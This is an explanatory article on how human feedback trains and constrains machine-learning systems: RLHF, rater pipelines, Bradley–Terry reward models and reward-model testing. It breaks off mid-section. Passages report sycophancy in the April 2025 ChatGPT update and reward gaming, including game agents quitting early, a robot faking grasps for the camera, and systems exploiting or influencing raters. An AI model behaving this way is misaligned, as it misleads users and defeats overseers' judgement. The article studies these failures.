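# Human feedback in training and constraining machine learning systems

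## What human feedback is and how it is used

Human feedback, in machine learning, is any judgement, correction, demonstration or veto by a person that changes what a learning system does. Most people have encountered it when a chatbot gives two answers to a question and they pick the better one. The company uses that choice, along with many others, to shape later answers. OpenAI's ChatGPT has shown pairs of answers under the line "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." A user quoted this line in a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, titled *Stupid Feature*, and objected to having to choose when both answers were wrong. Google runs similar votes in AI Studio, its website for trying out models.

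*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives a real example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One system answered "Jacob Zuma", who left office in 2018. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, since political positions change. The person judging the answers preferred the second. A judgement of which of two outputs is better is called a pairwise comparison. It records the question, the two answers and which one the person preferred, but not the reason. The person might have chosen this answer for its accuracy, its caution or just its length, and only a large number of comparisons can begin to separate these explanations.

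A single pick has no noticeable effect and doesn't change the conversation in which the person made it. Many picks together can affect a model in more than one way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty update, describes how the company tries a candidate version of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and side-by-side preferences before deciding whether to release it. For the faulty update, the company had also used the thumbs data directly in training. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT further on people's ordinary conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*.

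### Models, training and reward

The model is the learning system whose behaviour people want to change. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training adjusts the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's predictions of the next word are largely random. The training program adjusts the weights slightly after each sentence, over millions of sentences, until the model reliably produces "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the model keeps an element of chance, so the same question can yield different answers for a person to choose between.

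Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training on a very large amount of text gives the model its general command of language and much of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, such as good answers that people have written. Developers use human feedback mostly in post-training, which consists of fine-tuning and the steps that follow it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements in capability had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains had come largely from bigger models and more data.

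A reward is a number that rates an output or action, with higher meaning better. In reinforcement learning, the system tries something and receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely and poorly rewarded behaviour less likely. In a video game, the reward can be the score. A conversation has no score, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgements and give each output a number. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

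### The loop from action to judgement and back

Training on human feedback runs in a loop of five steps:

1. The system acts. It answers a question, moves a robot's arm or plays a stretch of a game.
2. A person judges the result. This person is the rater; many papers write "annotator" or "labeler".
3. The developer records the judgement, or a program turns it into a score.
4. A training algorithm changes the system's weights to favour what raters liked.
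5. The system acts again, with its new weights, and produces new material to judge.

OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT this way. It took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked a message the model had written, and had the model write several alternatives. The trainers ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI built reward models from the rankings, fine-tuned the chatbot against them, and repeated the process several times. Repetition matters because fine-tuning changes the model's answers. Rankings of earlier answers are a weaker guide to the new ones, which may have faults that no rater has seen.

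Most of the training loop runs without people. Raters judge a sample of outputs, a reward model generalises from their judgements, and the system then trains on outputs that no human reads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this as essential to making the method practical, since the system does not have to wait for a person and the person does not have to be there the whole time. This saves a lot of human time, but it also means that the system is trained mostly on a prediction of what people would have said, so any flaw in that prediction affects what it learns.

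### Improving a system and limiting it

People use their judgement to constrain a system as well as to improve it. They penalise certain outputs during training, refuse permission for an action, withhold a release, or switch the system off. In an intervention, a person takes over, corrects or stops a system while it is acting. At an approval gate, the system must wait until a person allows the next action.

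Some feedback changes the model and so affects everything it does afterwards, while other feedback changes only the current action. Both kinds can serve either purpose.

| | Changes the model | Changes only the current action |
|---|---|---|
| Improves behaviour | Raters compare answers and the developer trains on the comparisons | A user asks the chatbot to rewrite a paragraph; an operator nudges a robot's arm back on course |
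| Limits behaviour | The developer deducts points in training for dangerous answers | A person refuses an approval or presses the stop button |

A veto does not change a system's weights, so the system may well propose the same action in the same situation again unless someone has stored the veto and trained on it. A penalty in training carries over to new situations, but it only makes a behaviour rarer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a reason to want both. Current techniques lower the failure rates of AI systems, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require. Agents, which carry out tasks on their own, also leave people less opportunity to step in before a failure does harm.

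The faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 illustrates several of these controls. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The formal tests looked good and trial users liked the new version, so the company released it, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. The model proved sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This changed the model's behaviour in every conversation without changing its weights, so it falls between the two columns of the table. On Monday OpenAI began replacing the model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

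OpenAI's staff could have blocked the launch, and their own testers had warned them, but they gave more weight to the clicks. The company has since promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour at each launch, and to block a release because of qualitative warnings even when the measurements look favourable.

### Why people are asked at all

A designer who can write the goal down as a formula doesn't need human raters. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, give the example of a physical system that should use as little energy as possible over a run. Success is clearly defined there, and a program can measure it. Kaufmann and colleagues ask what the formula would be for a household robot or a car in busy city traffic. Any short list of measurable quantities leaves out things that people care about, and a system in training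 will find ways to score well without them. Game-playing agents, for example, have collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and have quit a game early to avoid losing points.

People can often recognise a good result even when they could not define or produce one. Demonstrations, in which the system imitates a person performing the task, require someone who does it well, and the system then struggles to do better than that person. Liu and colleagues argue that, for text, choosing between two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, and that qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes a supporting experiment from 2018 in which an agent named Deep TAMER, trained on people's approval and disapproval, performed the task better than the same people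 did.

The argument holds only if people can tell good results from bad ones. Kaufmann and colleagues note a dispute over how often they can. A system rewarded for human approval may learn to exploit mistakes in people's judgement, or to influence people to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### From Turing's machines to chat assistants

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In 1948 Alan Turing wrote *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, in which he compared simple machines to an infant's brain and discussed educating them through rewards and punishments. In 1950 he gave a definition that would still work today, in which a punishment makes the events just before it unlikely to recur and a reward makes them more likely to. He wrote that he had taught one such machine a few things, but by a method too unorthodox to count as a real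 success. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of them, so he wanted to give his machines instructions in a language as well. According to Lambert and colleagues, engineers took up the terms "reward" and "reinforcement" in the 1960s from the psychology of animal learning, while much of the mathematics came from control theory, the engineering of systems that correct their own output.

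In the 2000s researchers began to use ordinary people as teachers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot. They found that people rewarded past actions, as the algorithm assumed, but also gave rewards in advance to steer the robot's next action. When the researchers added a way for people to guide the robot, its learning improved significantly. In Knox and Stone's TAMER, the 2009 forerunner of Deep TAMER, a trainer reacted to each action with a negative, neutral or positive mark, which the system treated as its reward. In 2011 two groups independently proposed that people compare behaviours instead of marking them, an approach that became known as preference-based reinforcement learning.

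In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents for simulated control tasks and video games on people's choices between pieces of behaviour. Most later papers cite this work as the start of RLHF, although Christiano and colleagues used the older name. By 2019 researchers were using the method to train language models on people's choices among four candidate texts. They turned to pairs of summaries in 2020 and to general questions and instructions in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a product of this work, to the public in November 2022. Lambert and colleagues see a risk in the move to language, because the mathematics was developed for problems with a clear best solution and developers kept it nearly unchanged for conversation, where people's preferences differ and change over time.

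In 2026 human feedback is one of several training signals. Developers also use AI feedback, in which a model does the judging, usually by following written instructions, and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as unit tests on code. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained on human-preference rewards and automatic checks in the same batches. Anthropic still engages workers for tasks that include choosing between outputs, evaluating safety and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5. Critics object that human supervision is costly and inconsistent, and that it introduces errors of its own.

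## How people's judgements are collected

Before using people's judgements to train a model, a developer has to decide what to ask people for and how to record their answers. Every way of asking leaves out some information, which is often hard to recover later.

### The forms of feedback

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short note declining a wedding invitation. People could give feedback on the draft in any of these ways:

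| Form | What the person does | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Writes the note themselves | A complete example of a good answer | What a bad answer looks like, and which features of the example matter |
| Numeric rating | Gives the draft 4 out of 5 | How good the draft is, on that person's scale | The reason, and what a 4 means to that person |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two drafts | Which draft won | The reason, the margin, and whether either draft was any good |
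| Ranking | Puts four drafts in order | The winner of every pair among them | The reasons and the size of the gaps |
| Edit | Rewrites the second sentence | Where the fault lay and what should replace it | How serious the fault was, and whether the person liked the rest or just left it alone |
| Written critique | Writes "too cold, and it apologises three times" | The reason, and often the remedy | A number that a training algorithm can use directly |
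| Unrequested signal | Clicks thumbs-down, or has the chatbot regenerate the note | A reaction from someone who needed the note | The reason, and the views of everyone who clicked nothing |

A demonstration is detailed but hard to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that different goals can explain the same demonstration, and that people often don't behave the way they would want a machine to. For example, someone who writes a blunt two-line note may be in a hurry. Developers commonly train a model on demonstrations first and then refine it with comparisons.

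When a person edits a model's text, the developer can train on the corrected text as a demonstration or record a comparison in which the corrected version is preferred to the original. When a person corrects a robot's arm in mid-movement, the record is less complete because nobody sees how the uncorrected movement would have ended.

Written critiques need to be converted into numbers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple method in which a program classifies each comment as negative, neutral or positive and records it as −1, 0 or 1. For the wedding note, this would keep the verdict but lose the advice about apologies. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two projects from 2024 that kept more of the content by having a language model write the scoring rule as Python code and revise it in response to people's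 comments.

Metz and colleagues also separate feedback that a system requests from feedback that people volunteer. A developer who requests ratings chooses what people judge, whereas users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down choose for themselves, and they tend to bother only if the reply was very good or very bad. A thumbs-down from someone who rarely clicks therefore means more than a low score from a rater who has to score everything. Users who click nothing may be content or may never have noticed the button. A request to regenerate is harder still to interpret, since the user may have disliked the first answer or just wanted two to choose from.

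### How much one comparison can carry

Metz and colleagues call pairwise comparison a very limited way to provide feedback, and the arithmetic bears them out. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice between two drafts carries one bit at most, and less when the result is predictable. If the developer already expects the first draft to win with probability *p*, the choice yields on average

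H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. That comes to 1 when *p* is 0.5 and only about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. A five-point rating could carry up to 2.3 bits, and a ranking of four drafts, which has 24 possible orders, up to 4.6.

A comparison records which of two options a person preferred, but not why or by how much. Kaufmann and colleagues note that with so little information in each judgement, a reward model can easily attribute a preference to the wrong feature, or even to noise.

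Developers still often choose comparisons, because the extra information a rating can carry is useful only if raters apply the scale consistently. A rater who sees one draft alone usually judges it against a vague memory of other drafts. As the model improves, that standard shifts, and a draft that earned a 4 last month may earn a 3 today. In a comparison, the developer supplies the standard by showing the rater a second draft. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that comparisons are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias and inconsistency.

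Developers can collect more information in each rating session. Raters who rank several answers to one prompt read the prompt only once. In some interfaces, raters also record how strongly they prefer the winner. Others have an "equal" button, which developers usually treat as an equal chance of either answer being preferred, or a "can't compare" button, in which case developers drop the pair.

The form of the question can also change the answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1971 finding that people may choose A over B in a direct comparison but give B the higher rating. The same people judging the same answers could therefore push a model in opposite directions, depending on whether the developer asked for choices or ratings.

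### From prompt to recorded judgement

OpenAI combines several of these forms in an operation with the internal name Project Lily. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reported that OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and works through three stages:

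1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to be asking for.
3. Rate and critique a set of replies that ChatGPT has generated.

The summary is a sensible addition, because it can expose a low score that came from a misread request.

NVIDIA, the chip company, has published the instructions and filtering rules for its own collection of comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how raters compared replies to some 40,000 prompts. The researchers drew the prompts from two public collections of real chats, sampling them by language or by topic and complexity. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. Raters had to skip any prompt that contained personal data, needed knowledge of events after July 2024, or asked for medical, legal or financial advice. The instructions give a question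 about what to do when feeling depressed as one example of a prompt to skip, so a model trained only on these comparisons would get no direct guidance on answering it.

A developer can also choose questions by uncertainty. It trains several reward models and asks people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Kaufmann and colleagues warn against picking the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict, because the two options in such a pair tend to be nearly equal in quality and raters choose between them almost at random.

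Raters then receive instructions on how to judge responses. OpenAI's guide defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as human-like. NVIDIA's guide ranks overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, and uses length and complexity only to break ties. In one hard case from the guide, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One reply correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong, while another gets the date and city right but names England. The guide tells raters to prefer the first reply, even though it contains two mistakes and the other only one, because it answers the question correctly.

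NVIDIA's contractors screened the raters, who needed a relevant degree to judge science questions, experience as software engineers to judge code, and fluency in any other language they judged. Raters scored each reply on five scales. They then chose one of six verdicts, ranging from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better, or declared neither reply valid, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the web but not use AI tools, a rule meant to keep machine-written judgements out of the data.

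Three to five people independently judged each pair of replies. A filter then kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. For example, if five raters gave 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, where positive numbers favour the second reply, the filter kept 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2, meaning that the second reply is better. If even the three closest scores lay more than 2 points apart, NVIDIA dropped the pair. Wang and colleagues report high agreement among their raters and credit it partly to this filter. They also checked whether raters tended to favour whichever reply came first. The average score was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so any such tendency was slight.

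### The users whose conversations raters read

Real conversations show a developer what people ask, including things they meant to keep private. Cox found that in some of the Lily prompts, users ask ChatGPT not to share the content. The contractors don't see usernames, but the dashboard sometimes shows a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt. This summary describes what the person has used the chatbot for and may include where they live.

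OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references, and can remove too much or too little when it has limited context. The guide tells contractors to escalate any task that contains personal information, but they can do so only after reading it.

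404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. In *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, Constantin (2026) compares this with the practices of two competitors. Anthropic's reviewers read chats from people who have opted in, and the company says it removes account identifiers first. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers see some of the chats it saves.

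Constantin argues that European law already gives OpenAI a duty to inform users. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient could identify them. On that reading, hiding the usernames doesn't remove OpenAI's duty. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that the company misled them about how private their conversations were.

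### How wording decides what raters measure

Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have failed their driving test for the third time and can't stop crying. If the instructions ask only for the most helpful reply, raters could choose one that explains the most common reasons for failing, one that offers sympathy, or one that suggests ringing a friend tonight and booking a lesson on the manoeuvre that went wrong.

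A written definition narrows what "helpfulness" can mean, but definitions differ. NVIDIA's guide and *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a test of personalised chatbots, both produce helpfulness scores from 1 to 5. NVIDIA's guide gives full marks to a reply that fits the spirit of the request and acts on it accurately, without unnecessary information. *VIBE-Bench* defines helpfulness as supportive, concrete and usable guidance for managing distress, and reserves its top score for replies that combine emotional validation with easy steps. A strict reader of NVIDIA's guide might mark sympathy down as padding, while *VIBE-Bench* requires it for full marks.

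Asking raters the same question twice won't reveal that they interpret a word differently because, as Ghafouri and colleagues explain, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. If raters disagree because users want different things, the developer could tailor the model to each user, but if they have merely read a word differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

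Written justifications could help tell these cases apart if raters use their own words. *I Work in Hollywood*, a television writer's account of working as a rater, describes a project where raters graded replies from 1 to 5 and were expected to justify their scores with phrases copied from the scoring guide. Such justifications reveal little about how the rater understood the question.

### Who the raters are

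Even careful instructions leave room for judgement. How a rater interprets a phrase like "appropriately warm" depends on what the rater is used to, so the choice of raters affects the scores.

Technology companies usually find raters through contractors. Google has used thousands of people hired through GlobalLogic, a Hitachi company, to judge Gemini and Google's search summaries, according to reporting by The Guardian quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*. Some raters come from writing professions, including journalism. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* features reporters who do this work, including one who has done it for Meta.

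More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions worked on NVIDIA's collection, but 85% of the raters for general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada, with 57% in the United States alone. For code, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). A model trained on the general comparisons therefore learns mostly North American and British ideas of a good answer. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on survey research, warn that the same question often works differently in different cultural groups, so an average across groups can mislead.

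The firm that recruits raters may also affect their judgements. Scale AI supplied NVIDIA's raters for general questions, science and code, and they mostly called one reply "better". Another firm, Translated, supplied the raters for other languages, and their verdicts clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, deliberately or not, to give strong judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between the replies. The code prompts came from the same collection of chats as the multilingual ones and still drew strong verdicts, so the source of the prompts can't fully explain the difference. If the firms' habits are the cause, a reward model trained on the strength of these verdicts will treat quality differences as larger in English than in Korean only because different firms hired the raters.

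## How comparisons become a reward model

A single training run can require judgements on more than twice as many pairs of answers as NVIDIA's collection contains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained small language models to write stories. In each run, the model wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts at each of about 460 steps, which made about 88,000 pairs to judge. The study's main comparison had 16 such runs. Nobody could have judged the pairs in advance, because the model wrote them during training.

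Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the same problem with video games. Their agents played each game for 50 million time steps, or about 900 hours at the speed people watched the clips. Having people score all of it would have been too expensive. Instead, people judged less than 1% of the play, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict how people would judge the rest.

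### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score, *r*, and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance. As A's lead grows, its chance approaches 100% without reaching it. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

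Suppose 100 raters compare two notes declining a wedding invitation, and 73 of them prefer note A. Solving the formula for the score difference gives ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Real collections have only a few judgements on each pair, and the reward model also has to score answers that nobody has judged, so developers train the model to produce the scores.

For each comparison, the reward model scores both answers and the formula converts the difference into a probability. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the rater actually made. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all comparisons. A model that predicts a difference of 1 has a loss of 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. Other predictions would do worse with the same 100 raters:

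| Predicted difference (A minus B) | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the rater picks A | Loss if the rater picks B | Average over the 100 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.86 |

Predicting a difference of 3 is worse than predicting no difference, because the 27 raters who picked B add so much to the loss. The average loss is lowest where the prediction matches the raters' split. With only one rater for a pair, the loss would keep falling as the predicted difference grew. The main restraint on that growth is that the same weights also have to fit thousands of similar pairs, including some where raters chose the other way.

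Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as 102 and 101. If raters only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can vary between prompts, so a 4 for a poem and a 3 for a recipe don't show that the poem is better. Developers have to set the zero point themselves. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that fixing the score of one reference answer is enough to make the rest unique, while Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores to average zero. The scale does matter, since doubling every score would change a 73% prediction to 88%.

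### What the formula assumes

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's true score plus a random error, then picks the answer with the higher perceived score. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the probability of each choice is exactly the logistic function above.

The formula assumes that all raters share one preference, so it treats the 73–27 split as 100 people with the same taste who sometimes misjudge. The split could equally come from 73 people who like warm notes and 27 who like brief ones, and the formula can't distinguish the two cases. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on preferences that differ from person to person, even the best model got no more than 76% of choices right in any subject area.

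If errors are independent, one mistake doesn't help the developer predict the next. The formula also implies that raters almost never make mistakes when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues expected some mistakes however large the difference, so they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. With that change, the predicted chance that a rater picks the better option can never exceed 95%.

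Finally, choices must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Single scores can't represent circular preferences. This assumption also lets the model predict comparisons that nobody has made. If A scores 1 point higher than B, and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A should beat C 88% of the time. Real raters break all three assumptions to some degree, which distorts the scores.

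### The experiment of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks, such as running and balancing a pole, and seven Atari games. Contractors read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison typically took three to five seconds. For the games, contractors were instructed to play for five minutes before comparing clips.

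The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of those scores. The agent practised to raise its predicted score while people compared clips of its latest behaviour and the reward model trained on their choices.

These tasks had a true reward, such as the game score, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to check the results. They also trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on the choices of a synthetic rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

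On the robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. But for a four-legged robot called Ant, human comparisons worked clearly better than synthetic ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

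The games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. Agents trained on synthetic comparisons matched or came close to those trained on the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched them on Breakout or Space Invaders. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons beat those trained on the true reward with the same algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of this game were confusing to judge. Each result with human raters came from a single run, so small differences between human and synthetic comparisons may be due to chance.

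The researchers then taught behaviours that had no existing reward. They trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using about 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, while the researchers watched only short clips. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand. That worked too, but they found the result much less elegant.

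The experiment also tested whether comparisons train a better reward model than scores do. On the robot tasks, a model trained to predict comparisons worked much better than one trained to predict the true reward of each clip, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On the games, neither was consistently better.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the goal. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. The researchers concluded that people need to keep judging while the agent learns. OpenAI also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its hand in front of them instead, which looked like a grasp from the camera's angle. Adding thick lines to the picture helped people judge depth and fixed this problem.

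The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or a few seconds each, and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Comparing two pieces of text takes much longer.

### Reward models for text

To build a reward model for text, developers usually start with a trained language model. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a scoring head that outputs one number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B), and the head multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. Liu and colleagues point out that training only the head would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two answers' lists of numbers. In practice, developers often adjust the whole network.

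The collections of comparisons used to train reward models have grown much larger. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes a widely used reward model from the Skywork series, which has 8 billion weights and learned from 80,000 pairs. The later Skywork-Reward-V2 models learned from about 26 million pairs.

*RMGAP* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward model. A scalar reward model has a scoring head. An implicit reward model is a language model already trained on preferences, whose output probabilities serve as scores. A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, and may either just name the better answer or write out its reasoning first.

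Reasoning lets the model check details, but developers need a way to train that reasoning. Raychev and colleagues tried several methods on a model with 4 billion weights, which agreed with their reference labels on 60.0% of story pairs before they trained it. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts, regardless of the reasoning, raised it to 83.2%.

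### How sure a reward model is

A single score doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A predicted difference of 1 between two answers may be based on hundreds of similar comparisons, or it may be a guess about an unfamiliar kind of answer. Developers can train several scoring heads from different random starting points and measure how much their scores differ. They can also use Bayesian statistics to infer which weights for a single head are plausible given the data.

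Suppose the heads give answer A an average score of 2 and answer B an average of 1, each plus or minus 0.6. The best estimate is that people would prefer A 73% of the time. But A could lead by as much as 2.2 or trail by as much as 0.2, so the figure could be anywhere from 45% to 90%. Because the two score ranges overlap, the scores don't reliably show which answer is better.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods by researchers at ETH Zurich, warns that the missing zero point can spoil the measurement. If one head scores a pair of answers 2 and 1 and another scores them 102 and 101, both favour the same answer by the same margin, yet their scores are 100 points apart. Developers must therefore push each head's scores towards an average of zero, a step they often overlook, according to the study.

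No method in the study was consistently best. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, and methods that left the language model unchanged did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the study attributes to overconfidence. The study didn't use any of these reward models to train another model, so it can't show how much the uncertainty estimates would help in such training.

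Statisticians have long known how to put confidence intervals around Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed list of competitors, such as chess players. Liu and colleagues explain that this is harder for a reward model because it must score an unlimited range of new answers, raters differ, and developers often choose later comparisons based on earlier ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) addresses part of the problem by fitting one reward model to raters of differing reliability and estimating the uncertainty of its scores. How to handle all of these complications at once remains largely an open problem.

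### Testing reward models

The basic test of a reward model is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. "Better" can mean preferred by people or objectively correct. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a benchmark of the second kind, PPE Correctness, which has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses per prompt.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by asking reward models to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gets only 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth category has prompts with several right answers. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer. Leading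 models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best, an 8-billion-weight model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, averaged 84.1 but scored only 66.3 on precise instructions.

Most of the prompts were unpublished, which guards against testing reward models on prompts they were trained on. For its earlier model, Skywork had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with prompts in the original RewardBench.

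*OSReward* (2026) describes about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for reward models used to train agents that operate a computer. The best model it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, reached 89.7%.

But training with an accurate reward model doesn't necessarily produce a good language model. Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the reward models picked the best of 16 answers. The scores were much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good language models. Some high scorers did much worse, especially those built from a different starting model than the one being trained.

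Raychev and colleagues found a similar gap in story writing. They used a large reference judge, trained on Reddit votes, both to label the training data for smaller reward models and to rate the resulting stories. Reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference judge more often at every size, but those that gave only a verdict trained the better writing model in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a reasoning reward model trained a better writing model when it was partway through its own training and 79.2% accurate than it did later, when it was 82.3% accurate.

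These results depend heavily on the reference judge, which also gave its verdicts without reasoning and came from the same family of models. In one setting, it gave the higher rating to a writer that began 94% of its sampled stories with the same line. The researchers also had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories. It chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of them, which is too close to an even split to show which side's stories were better.

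## How the score changes the model

Once developers have a reward model, they use it to train the original model further, so that answers with high scores become more likely. Liu and colleagues explain that a model trained for the score alone could drift far from its earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model, a copy they keep from before this training, usually the version they had fine-tuned on demonstrations.

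### What the training aims for

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Take an output that the model has written, divide its current probability by its probability under the reference model, and take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of this number over everything the model writes. It is zero when the two models are identical. Training tries to maximise

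average score − β × KL divergence

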